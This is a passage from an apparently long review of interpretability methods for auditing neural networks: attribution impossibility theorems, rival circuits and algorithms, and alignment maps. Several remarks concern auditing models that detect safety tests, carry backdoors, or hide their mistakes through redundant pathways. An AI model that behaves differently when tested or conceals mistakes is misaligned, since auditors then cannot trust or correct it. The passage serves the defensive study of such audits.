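| A | 0.2 | Rises from 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | Falls from 0.55 to 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | Falls from 0.55 to 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| D | 0.8 | Rises from 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.3 |

A small raise would help the applicant under network A and hurt them under network B, but income's score is zero in both. Income's score is positive under network C, where a raise would hurt, and negative under network D, where a raise would help. Joining the values in each row with straight lines gives a function that a small network can compute.

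### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a statistical test. Suppose someone wants to know whether a network's output rises or falls with a feature between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ, and has only the scores to go on. A test is any rule that turns the scores into an answer, possibly with some randomness. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all the rising networks under consideration, that it answers "rising". Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all the falling ones, that it answers "falling". For every complete and linear attribution method and every test,

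specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the scores and answers "falling" at random 30 per cent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which reaches this limit. Using the scores therefore can't guarantee better results than random guessing. The theorem holds for any pair of local behaviours, not just rising and falling.

If a test returns "falling" with probability q when the score is zero, it is right about network B with probability q and about network A with probability 1 − q. Its sensitivity is therefore at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q, so their sum is at most 1.

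Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general case by building such a pair for any two behaviours. They keep the chosen behaviour inside the interval around xⱼ and attach a straight line at each end. They then tilt one line until the baseline average equals f(x) minus the score they want, so any local behaviour can occur with any score. When there are more features, the constructed network depends on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

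The proof requires that the feature vary continuously around its current value and that part of the baseline lie outside the interval, since otherwise tilting the lines would change nothing. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same argument to work for discrete features with more than a few possible values. They also assume that the class of possible networks is rich enough to contain the functions they construct. Multi-layer perceptrons meet this assumption if they are large enough, because they can then compute any function made of linear pieces. Linear models do not meet it, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

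The theorem covers the most common version of SHAP, which fills in the missing features from the baseline regardless of the fixed features' values. Another version draws the missing features from inputs that resemble x in the fixed features. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for that version but have not proved one.

The same trick works on ordinary networks, not just on the very unusual ones that ignore all but one of their inputs, because the SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores of a sum of two functions are the sums of their scores. If we add to any loan network a term that depends only on income, is zero between 45 and 55, and averages 0.2 over the baseline, then income's score falls by 0.2 for applicants who earn about 50, but the network's output for them doesn't change.

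If the baseline is the training data, such a term changes the output for many other people and may make the network less accurate. With a single artificial baseline, the scores can be changed without these effects. If the baseline is a black image, for example, changing an image classifier's output only for nearly black images shifts the total of the Integrated Gradients scores for every ordinary photograph but leaves the classifier's output for those photographs unchanged.

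### Recourse, irrelevant features and plain gradients

The theorem covers two common uses of attributions. In recourse, a person wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, on average over nearby values. In a search for spurious features, an analyst wants to know whether slightly changing a feature leaves the output constant or changes it by at least some amount ε. Complete and linear scores are not guaranteed to answer either question better than guessing.

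Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values (the averages that SHAP computes) as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for patients' survival. A criterion either applies or doesn't, so the proof does not directly cover this case, but a zero can still mislead. Suppose adding one criterion raises the result by 1 when a second criterion is absent and lowers it by 1 when the second is present. The two effects cancel, so the first criterion's Shapley value is zero.

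Simpler methods can do better on very local questions. The gradient is the slope of the output in each feature at x, and uses no baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in a small enough neighbourhood the gradient always distinguishes outputs that barely move from outputs that move noticeably. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail at this task however small the neighbourhood is, because distant baseline inputs still affect their scores.

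How small the neighbourhood must be depends on the network. The function K(z − x)² has zero slope at x but changes by Kδ² at distance δ, and K can be arbitrarily large. The proof chooses the neighbourhood after fixing the function, so a guarantee for a whole class of networks also needs a limit on how quickly their slopes can change.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) develops this point into a general theory. An explanation rules out some of the functions that could have produced a prediction. It counts as informative if the remaining functions form a less complex set, measured by how well functions in the set can fit random labels. By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general. Gradients become informative when the functions'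 slopes and curvature stay below low limits, and SHAP does when the trees are shallow. A guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood can also help.

Günther and colleagues go too far in concluding that without such assurances an auditor can deduce nothing tangible from today's local explanations. An explanation can rule out many functions without making the remaining set less complex, and an auditor who has the gradient knows the slope at x. But the auditor has no reason to expect the same slope a short distance away.

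### How often the scores mislead

The theorem concerns guarantees, which a test loses if it fails on a single network. To study average behaviour instead, Bilodeau and colleagues consider the functions f(z) = azⁿ − z at the point z = 1, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the average of Xⁿ over the baseline lies between 1/2 and 1, the score has the wrong sign for between 25 and 50 per cent of these functions.

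For example, let n = 2 and take a baseline with an average of 0 and an average square of 0.6. The score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 per cent of the time. The error rate depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the single point 0, the score is a − 1 and only about 15 per cent of the signs are wrong. The result shows that attributions can fail often even for simple functions, but it doesn't give an error rate for trained networks.

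Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data on wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and abalone, and three were collections of small images. They trained ten networks with different random seeds on each dataset and picked 20 test examples. For each example, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, recorded how the output responded, and checked whether the attribution had predicted the response. They repeated this with 40 thresholds for the attribution score to obtain ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate and follow the diagonal when predictions are guesses.

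SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Three local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over random nearby inputs), and LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input). But in many other cases they were no better than guessing, and there was no way to tell in advance how well they would do without strong knowledge of the dataset and the network. On images, every method was near chance.

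Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the local methods did better on tabular data because the networks trained on it can be quite simple. The image results are harder to interpret because each feature was a single pixel, which usually has little effect on a classification. People who use attributions on images tend to look at whole regions, which the experiment did not test. The experiment also included no language models.

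### Asking the network directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network on inputs that answer it. They work out the cost for spurious features. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in the input. To find out whether changes of up to δ in p features can move the output by ε, an analyst tries n random changes of that size and reports an effect if any of them moves the output. This test never raises a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with a probability of at least

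1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ)ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough to detect an effect of one feature more than 90 per cent of the time. Detecting an effect of ten features changed together takes roughly 20,000 runs, and twenty features take about 200 million. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing the queries does much better in the worst case. An auditor who has the weights has other options, such as the verifiers that Hadad and colleagues used.

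Many audit questions can be answered with a few queries. To find out whether a model refused a request because the prompt mentioned a safety test, an auditor can delete the mention and run the model again a few times. A near-zero attribution score for the mention would be weaker evidence and would usually take longer to compute. Direct testing requires many more queries when the auditor doesn't know which words to change together, as with a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

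### Rankings that change with retraining

An attribution that is faithful to one network may be wrong for another trained on the same data. Suppose a credit model can use an applicant's income or their debt-to-income ratio, and the two are strongly correlated. Two training runs with different random seeds may produce one model that relies mostly on income and another that relies mostly on the ratio.

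Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking places one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do. A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training process could produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of features without ties, a property unrelated to the completeness axiom.

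The proof by Caraker and colleagues assumes what they call the Rashomon property, meaning that for any two features in a correlated group, one possible model gives more importance to the first and another gives more importance to the second. A complete ranking has to put one of the credit features on top, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income on top for every model, including the one that relies mostly on the ratio, so it is unfaithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

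The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption, so it matters only where that assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it holds for any randomised training method that treats the correlated features alike. The assumption can fail if the features are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the method has a built-in preference for certain features. For neural networks, they claim the result only if training makes one feature in each correlated group dominant. They acknowledge that their argument that the assumption is inevitable is partly informal, but the theorem does not depend on the informal part.

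Caraker and colleagues found this instability in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They propose training several models and averaging the importance scores, so that features whose order was arbitrary come out tied. They estimate that 25 models are enough to bring the share of reversed rankings below 1 per cent.

An alignment audit rarely needs this kind of stability. If two training runs produce models that rely on different features, an accurate audit should rank the features differently for each. But the theorem matters when a developer retrains a model after an audit, or when an auditor wants to generalise from one model to others trained the same way. In those cases, averaging over 25 models would be reasonable for a credit scorer, but a frontier language model costs far too much to train 25 times.

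### The cost of exact Shapley values

SHAP scores can also be slow to compute, because the formula for each score runs over every subset of the other features. For additive models, linearity reduces each score to a calculation with one feature, which is fast when each feature has only a few possible values.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that this shortcut no longer works when the model answers yes or no by comparing the sum with a threshold. Computing exact Shapley values is then #P-complete, even if the features are independent, but it becomes feasible again when the model's weights have low precision. For neural networks, the problem is at least NP-hard.

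In practice, software estimates the average from a sample of subsets. Bilodeau and colleagues used 500 samples in their experiments on tabular data. When the output has a limited range, the error shrinks predictably as the sample grows. The difficulty of computing exact values is therefore a smaller obstacle for audits than the attributions' lack of information about local behaviour.

### Attributions among internal features

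Researchers also use attributions to measure how a language model's internal parts affect each other and the output. Bilodeau and colleagues' argument partly carries over, because the layers above a given layer form a network whose inputs are that layer's activations. If someone computes SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores for those activations, with a baseline far from their current values, the same proof applies as long as the remaining layers are rich enough. A score then need not indicate how the output responds to a small change in an activation.

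People who search for circuits usually want to know what happens when they replace a component's activation with its value from another prompt. A baseline is useful here because it can be set to that value. If only one component changes, completeness then makes its Integrated Gradients score exactly equal to the effect of the replacement.

Testing each replacement separately takes one run of the model per component. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by the slope of the output. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes how this fails where the output is flat. Suppose the output is the smaller of a and 1, and the replacement would lower a from 3 to 0. The output would fall from 1 to 0, but its slope at a = 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. The average slope between 0 and 3 is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives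 the correct answer of 1. A common variant of attribution patching, described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), earlier work had not established in general when the basic estimate is reliable.

*FlyHack* (2026) compares such scores with the measured effect of changing each connection separately, in a model of vision whose wiring follows a map of real neural connections. The important connections ranked highly whatever baseline the scores used, but the sizes of the scores were meaningful only for the intervention they were designed to predict, such as setting a connection to zero. This suggests that such scores are more useful to auditors for choosing which components to test than for reporting how much each component matters.

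Attribution graphs trace how a language model's internal features contribute to one another on a single prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first build a substitute for the model by replacing its perceptron layers with a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce those layers' outputs using a few active features out of millions. They freeze the attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and the scaling factors that normalise activations. They also add error terms so that the substitute's activations match the original's exactly on that prompt.

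In this substitute, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is a weight that stays fixed for the prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input before the feature's activation threshold.

Although this sum resembles completeness, the impossibility theorem does not apply to a single edge, because a linear effect has a constant slope between the baseline and the current value. Halving the activation of s halves its contribution to t. However, the substitute and the real model may respond differently to the same change.

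Ameisen and colleagues tested this by switching off features in the language model itself. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds similar graphs for an image generator, notes that a graph can be internally consistent and still mispredict what happens in the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates a failure in a toy model with known workings, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with one-step shortcuts.

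An attribution graph can leave out the part of the computation that matters. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features connected with the letter B but did not explain how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that step depended on attention patterns, which the graph treats as fixed. In another test, they scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and the model refused it. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not trace the refusal to its source.

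Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as sources of hypotheses that need testing by intervention. If an edge suggests a worrying mechanism, an auditor can test it by suppressing the first feature in the real model and measuring the second. A missing edge is much weaker evidence than a present one, because the first feature may still influence the second through attention, through features that are inactive on that prompt, or through the error terms.

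## Many circuits and algorithms that fit the same network

Two rival explanations of a network can both pass every test that researchers give them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such rivals in networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. They count two explanations as incompatible if both are meant to explain the same behaviour in the same kind of terms but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

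### Starting from a circuit or from an algorithm

Some researchers first look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour on its own, then work out what its neurons compute. Others first guess an algorithm, then look for groups of neurons whose activations could represent the algorithm's intermediate values. They check each guess with interchange interventions, as in the earlier example of the network that adds three numbers.

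Méloux and colleagues found four kinds of ambiguity. Searches that started from a circuit turned up several circuits, and also several interpretations of a single circuit. When the search started from an algorithm, several algorithms fit the network, and one algorithm could fit in several places.

### Exclusive-or with six hidden neurons

Exclusive-or outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute it as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods give the same outputs but different intermediate values, so it makes sense to ask which one a network uses.

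Méloux and colleagues trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, then ran every possible circuit as a standalone network. They found 85 circuits that made no errors.

To interpret a circuit, they searched layer by layer for a logic gate that matched each neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count activations above 0.5 as "true", but AND if we raise the cutoff to 1.5. Either reading is acceptable as long as the later neurons also have gates that fit it. The 85 circuits had 535.8 interpretations each on average, or about 45,500 in total.

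For the other strategy, Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. Both algorithms fit the network, in 159 different placements. The researchers call these placements perfect minimal mappings, "perfect" because every interchange intervention had the predicted effect and "minimal" because the count leaves out redundant variants.

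These totals overstate the disagreement. A second network of the same shape has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, but some of those interpretations differ only in cases that never arise. For example, suppose a neuron takes input from two others, the first standing for "not both" and the second for "neither". One can label it "either of the two" or "the first". These labels differ only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false, which is impossible.

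Méloux and colleagues also tried 56 formulas for exclusive-or on this second network. Four of them fitted, in 12 placements. All four combine "both" and "at least one", or their negations, so they amount to one algorithm written in four ways. The same neuron stands for "both" in every placement, but either of two neurons can stand for "at least one", so the real ambiguity is about location.

### Larger networks and more tasks

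The number of explanations grows quickly with network size. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median was 38 explanations when the search started from circuits and 8 when it started from algorithms. With five, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. The 910,000 figure is an undercount, because Méloux and colleagues examined only circuits that leave out more than 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping.

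By contrast, when networks of a fixed size were trained on more logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and then levelled off. This is probably because a network that learns more tasks has less spare capacity. Language models perform many tasks but are also far larger, and these experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

Better training did not remove the problem either. Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fit the same network. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29, but more than doubled the total number of interpretations.

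Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using images from the MNIST dataset. It had two layers of 128 neurons, then three layers of three neurons and a single output. They could list circuits only for the small last layers, where they found 3,209 that worked. Each of these can be joined to all the earlier layers, so the full network has at least as many. This shows that the ambiguity isn't limited to logic gates, but the part they searched was no larger than the exclusive-or networks.

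### Why the smallest circuit is not the answer

Researchers often prefer the simplest explanation that fits, which here would be the circuit that leaves out the most of the network. That rule did not single out one explanation in these experiments, because circuits can tie for smallest and even a very small circuit can have several interpretations. In the second network, one of the 12 sparsest circuits had 24 interpretations.

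Finding a unique smallest circuit would not show that it is the right explanation either. Suppose a network has two pathways that each produce the behaviour, one with three neurons and one with four. Both run on every input, and the smaller one is no more real than the other. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a single extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a different explanation. Small circuits are easier to read, but an auditor needs some other reason to believe that the smallest one describes how the network works.

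### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for alternatives to a circuit they have already found. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for alternatives in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They used a standard task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A circuit, here a set of connections between components, completes this sentence correctly if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John".

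Repeating the search with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections produced a second circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both got every example right. After 20 searches, 7,382 connections had appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 had appeared in every circuit.

The second circuit does not behave like a backup that takes over when the first fails, although language models do have such backups. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's connections in place, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46 per cent, about what guessing would give. Either the 96 connections the circuits share are crucial, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit when the first is gone.

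Chen and colleagues use a theorem about sums to explain why there are so many circuits. If each connection adds its own amount to the score that separates the two names, a circuit's score is the sum of those amounts. Twenty connections have about a million subsets, and their sums all fall within a limited range, so many are nearly equal. Small differences in score don't change the answer as long as the right name scores higher by some margin, so very different sets of connections can give the same answers.

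They conclude that the circuits are all active when the model runs normally and that none of them is *the* mechanism. The theorem also allows a more deflationary reading, since a set of connections can produce the right answer without being a unit that the model relies on. With tens of thousands of connections to choose from, a good enough search may assemble a working circuit from parts of a larger computation.

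### Every subset of twelve neurons

Claims about mechanisms often rest on one striking intervention. The interpretability company Goodfire gave the model Qwen3-32B a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered Simba, the hero. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied how much of such a group is necessary, using new groups from smaller models instead of Goodfire's neurons. Yavuz selected groups of 12 because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, few enough to try them all.

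Each question takes two steps to answer. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz ran each model on the first step alone, copied the activations of the 12 neurons into a run on the full question, and checked whether the model now preferred the intermediate answer, Simba.

| Model | Questions where the whole group changed the answer | Fewest neurons needed for the *Lion King* question | Of the changed questions, those where two separate subsets each sufficed |
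|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never changed an answer, so the selected neurons mattered, but the whole group was rarely necessary. In 17 of 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough on their own.

Such alternatives were more common when the model was unsure. Yavuz measured confidence by the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and the intermediate one. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a gap below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger gap. The finding is tentative because Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing the first results and the sample is small.

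Simple addition would produce the same pattern, since the neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose the 12 neurons can lower the gap by 6 in total. If the gap is 2, there may be three separate subsets that each change the answer, but if the gap is 5, there can't be two separate subsets that do. So whether a group looks unique depends partly on how close the model was to changing its answer, as well as on how the model is wired.

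### Thousands of defensible analyses

Two competent auditors may also use different settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used GPT-2 and the task with the two names to measure how much this matters for the documentation that the EU's AI Act requires of high-risk systems. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score connections, what to replace removed activations with, how to measure success and which prompts to sample, and took every option from published software. Mahale made the analysis plan public before beginning the main experiment.

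Of the 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour is located in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involves. Mahale then calculated how often two analyses led to different statements.

| What was the same in both analyses | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
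| The measure of success | 59.4% |
| The size of the circuit | 27.5% |
| The size of the circuit, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |
| The size only, with random circuits | 42.3% |

The most common statement, produced by 41 per cent of the analyses, was that many components in the early layers are responsible. The second most common, at 28 per cent, was that a few components in the late layers are responsible. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if a large majority of defensible analyses produce it, with a threshold of at least 80 per cent.

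Much of the disagreement comes from circuits that explain little. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent depending on the circuit's size. Disagreement among circuits that fail at the task is weak evidence that good explanations conflict. But even among larger circuits, with 2,000 connections, 57 per cent of pairs led to different statements. The study also covers only one model and one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no circuit.

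Varying results don't prove that several explanations are equally good. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) distinguish instability, which better estimates or more data might reduce, from non-identifiability, which would remain with unlimited data. When they redrew the prompts at random 100 times, pairs of the resulting circuits shared an average of 56 per cent of their combined connections across three models and three tasks. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 80 per cent overlap as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

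### Different circuits, same computation

Circuits with different connections may still carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this with a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). The model receives a sequence of random words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to supply the next word. They drew the words from four frequency ranges, from rare to common, plus a mixture, and extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

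Connections found only with rare words helped almost as much with common ones, even though the circuits looked specialised. Circuits for rare words were usually larger, and circuits for different frequencies overlapped less than circuits for the same frequency. In the four largest models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions accounted for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. In those models, swapping internal activations between prompts with rarer and more common words gave the predicted output at least 94 per cent of the time.

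Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or looking up a memorised answer, depending on the prompt's first word. In six of these models, a separate test confirmed that the rules used different components. In those six, the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

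Makou and colleagues' method found a common core, while Chen and colleagues found almost none. This could be because Makou and colleagues required a connection to appear in most conditions rather than in every circuit and, unlike Chen and colleagues, did not penalise overlap.

Mahale argues that the circuits in the GPT-2 study were not interchangeable in this way, because they tended to get different examples right. After correcting for chance, they hardly agreed at all. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two circuits that are each right 95 per cent of the time and make unrelated mistakes will agree on about 90 per cent of examples but have zero agreement after the correction. Such circuits could share a mechanism and differ only in how their missing parts cause errors.

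For simple copying, the best evidence suggests that different circuits each capture part of one computation. An auditor can therefore extract several circuits and keep the connections that recur, as Makou and colleagues recommend. Nobody has shown that the same holds for behaviours like deception, which a network may well produce in more than one way.

### Is one true explanation necessary?

Perhaps an explanation only has to let people predict and control what the network does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defends this view and treats explanations as simplified models built to answer a stated set of questions. Physicists, for example, accept both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions.

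The comparison with physics is too favorable to circuits, because the two formulations agree on every prediction, while two circuits that agree on the tested prompts may disagree on others. An auditor looking for a backdoor cares about those other prompts. The pragmatic view works well if the stated questions include the ones that matter to the audit, and if somebody tests the explanation on prompts that weren't used to find it.

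Stricter criteria could also narrow the set of explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two problems that need different remedies. If the rules allow too many kinds of explanation, researchers should tighten them, for example by requiring explanations to be simple. If the network itself has several sufficient pathways, requiring simplicity doesn't help, and researchers need more interventions.

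Suppose the output is 1 whenever A or B is active, and both are active on the input in question. A alone and B alone are equally small circuits, so the smallest-circuit rule doesn't determine which one to pick. Switching off either one alone doesn't change the output, but switching off both does. These three tests show that the right explanation is "A or B", but with many possible pathways there are too many combinations to test.

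Méloux and colleagues, who studied small networks, suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component. The mapping from the network to the algorithm also needs limits, because interchange interventions can't narrow the choice of algorithm if the mapping is unrestricted.

### What an auditor can still conclude

If an auditor finds that removing certain neurons stops a behaviour, that finding remains true however many other explanations fit the network. Anyone with access to the weights can repeat the experiment. But the finding applies only to the prompts and removal method the auditor used, and it doesn't establish what the neurons do.

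In another of Yavuz's experiments, a model answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because the activations barely changed from question to question. The model's answers depended on the 12 neurons, but there was no sign that these neurons carried information about any particular city. Comparing them only with random neurons would not have revealed this.

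*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that removing the components in one task's circuit harmed an unrelated task about as much as the circuit's own task, although circuits made of individual neurons were more specific. An auditor who claims to have found the neurons behind a model's deception should therefore check whether removing them also harms unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic.

None of these experiments shows that the mechanism it identifies is the only one at work. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit" among the common gaps between evidence and claims. *Position* (2026), which calls on researchers to state their assumptions, names two that this step relies on: that the circuit includes every pathway that matters, and that the intervention doesn't activate a dormant one.

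The difference matters most when a developer tries to repair a model. Suppose an auditor finds a circuit that makes a model hide its mistakes, and the developer removes it. If a second pathway can produce the same behaviour, the model may still hide its mistakes on some prompts. The developer can check for this behaviour by testing the repaired model on a sample of new prompts, and the results can support a statistical claim about untested prompts. Studying the original circuit more closely would not reveal the second pathway.

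An auditor also cannot clear a model by finding a circuit that reproduces its honest answers and contains no component that responds to signs of a safety test. The model may still have such a component elsewhere. The auditor has shown only that the model could give those answers without detecting the test.

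## Matching any algorithm to any network

Méloux and colleagues found rival algorithms in tiny networks by looking for groups of neurons that could hold each intermediate value. Larger networks usually spread a value over many neurons, so researchers first transform a layer's activations and look for the value in the result. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the transformation can be arbitrarily complex, a network matches every algorithm for its task under mild assumptions.

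### Algorithms and networks as causal graphs

Psychologists use a task called hierarchical equality to test abstract thinking in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs, and "no" if they match in only one.

The obvious algorithm has two intermediate values. B₁ is 1 if the first pair match and 0 if they differ, B₂ is defined the same way for the second pair, and the answer is "yes" if B₁ = B₂. The algorithm's causal graph has a node for each value and arrows from each value to those that depend on it. An intervention sets a node to some value and recomputes everything downstream.

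A network is a causal graph too, with neurons as nodes. This one, simplified from an example that Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, performs the task when each object is 0 or 1:

- p = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and q = max(0, x₂ − x₁);
- r = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and s = max(0, x₄ − x₃);
- u = max(0, p + q − r − s) and v = max(0, r + s − p − q);
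- the answer is "yes" if u + v = 0.

If the first pair match, p and q are both 0; otherwise one of them is 1. So p and q together correspond to B₁, and r and s to B₂, while u and v correspond to nothing in the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines an alignment as a grouping of this kind together with rules for translating each group's activations into a value. Written as an equation, the condition for a causal abstraction is that, for every intervention i on the groups,

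translation of (the network run under i) = the algorithm run under (the translation of i).

In the base input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first two values match and the last two differ, so the answer is "no". If we replace p and q with their values from a run on the source input (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first two values differ, then p + q and r + s are both 1 and the network answers "yes". The algorithm also answers "yes" when B₁ changes from 1 to 0.

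### Looking for variables in a trained network

Trained networks rarely hold each value in its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier experiments on a network trained for hierarchical equality found no set of neurons that held B₁ or B₂. The researchers found both values after rotating the layer, that is, describing the same activations along new axes.

Suppose two neurons hold m = B₁ + B₂ and n = B₁ − B₂. Overwriting either neuron would disturb both values. But (m + n)/2 is B₁ and (m − n)/2 is B₂, so a researcher can convert to these coordinates, replace the first and convert back. The conversion is an alignment map, written φ. It has to be invertible, because the network can only continue from ordinary activations. The edited activations, which result from a distributed intervention, are

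h′ = φ⁻¹(coordinates for B₁ from the source, all other coordinates from the base).

Researchers usually find φ by distributed alignment search. They freeze the network's weights, choose a layer and decide how many coordinates each variable gets. For many pairs of base and source inputs, they work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap. Gradient descent then adjusts φ to make that answer more likely, by minimising

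−Σ log p(algorithm's answer | base input, swap).

Interchange-intervention accuracy on new pairs measures how well the result works. The search rewards φ only for producing the right outputs and does not check whether the network itself computes B₁.

The researchers also have to decide how complicated φ may be. If φ leaves the activations unchanged, each variable must occupy its own neurons. If φ is a rotation, a variable can lie along any direction. This fits the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information in directions or flat subspaces. To allow curved encodings as well, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks, in which each layer's input can be recovered exactly from its output.

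### How a map can do the algorithm's work

Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for hierarchical equality that never compares B₁ with B₂. Its two intermediate values are D₁, which is 1 if the objects in the first pair match, and D₂, which is the final answer, computed in one step from all four objects. The output copies D₂, and D₁ is not used.

The circuit still passes every interchange test for the algorithm that compares B₁ with B₂. Let φ map (D₁, D₂) to B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = "D₁ equals D₂", which is 1 exactly when the second pair match. Then φ⁻¹ sets D₂ to "B₁ equals B₂". After any swap, φ⁻¹ therefore writes the algorithm's answer into D₂, and the circuit copies it to the output.

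No linear map can do this, because under a linear map the change a swap makes to the activations depends only on the difference between source and base. Suppose the first pair differ in the base and match in the source, and D₂ has the same value in the base and the source. The swap has to lower D₂ if it is 1 and raise it if it is 0, but the difference between source and base is the same in both cases.

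Sutter and colleagues extend the trick to ordinary networks. They prove that, given any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions, some alignment map gives every interchange intervention the predicted effect.

| Assumption | Meaning | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could number all the possible inputs | Yes, for text and digital images |
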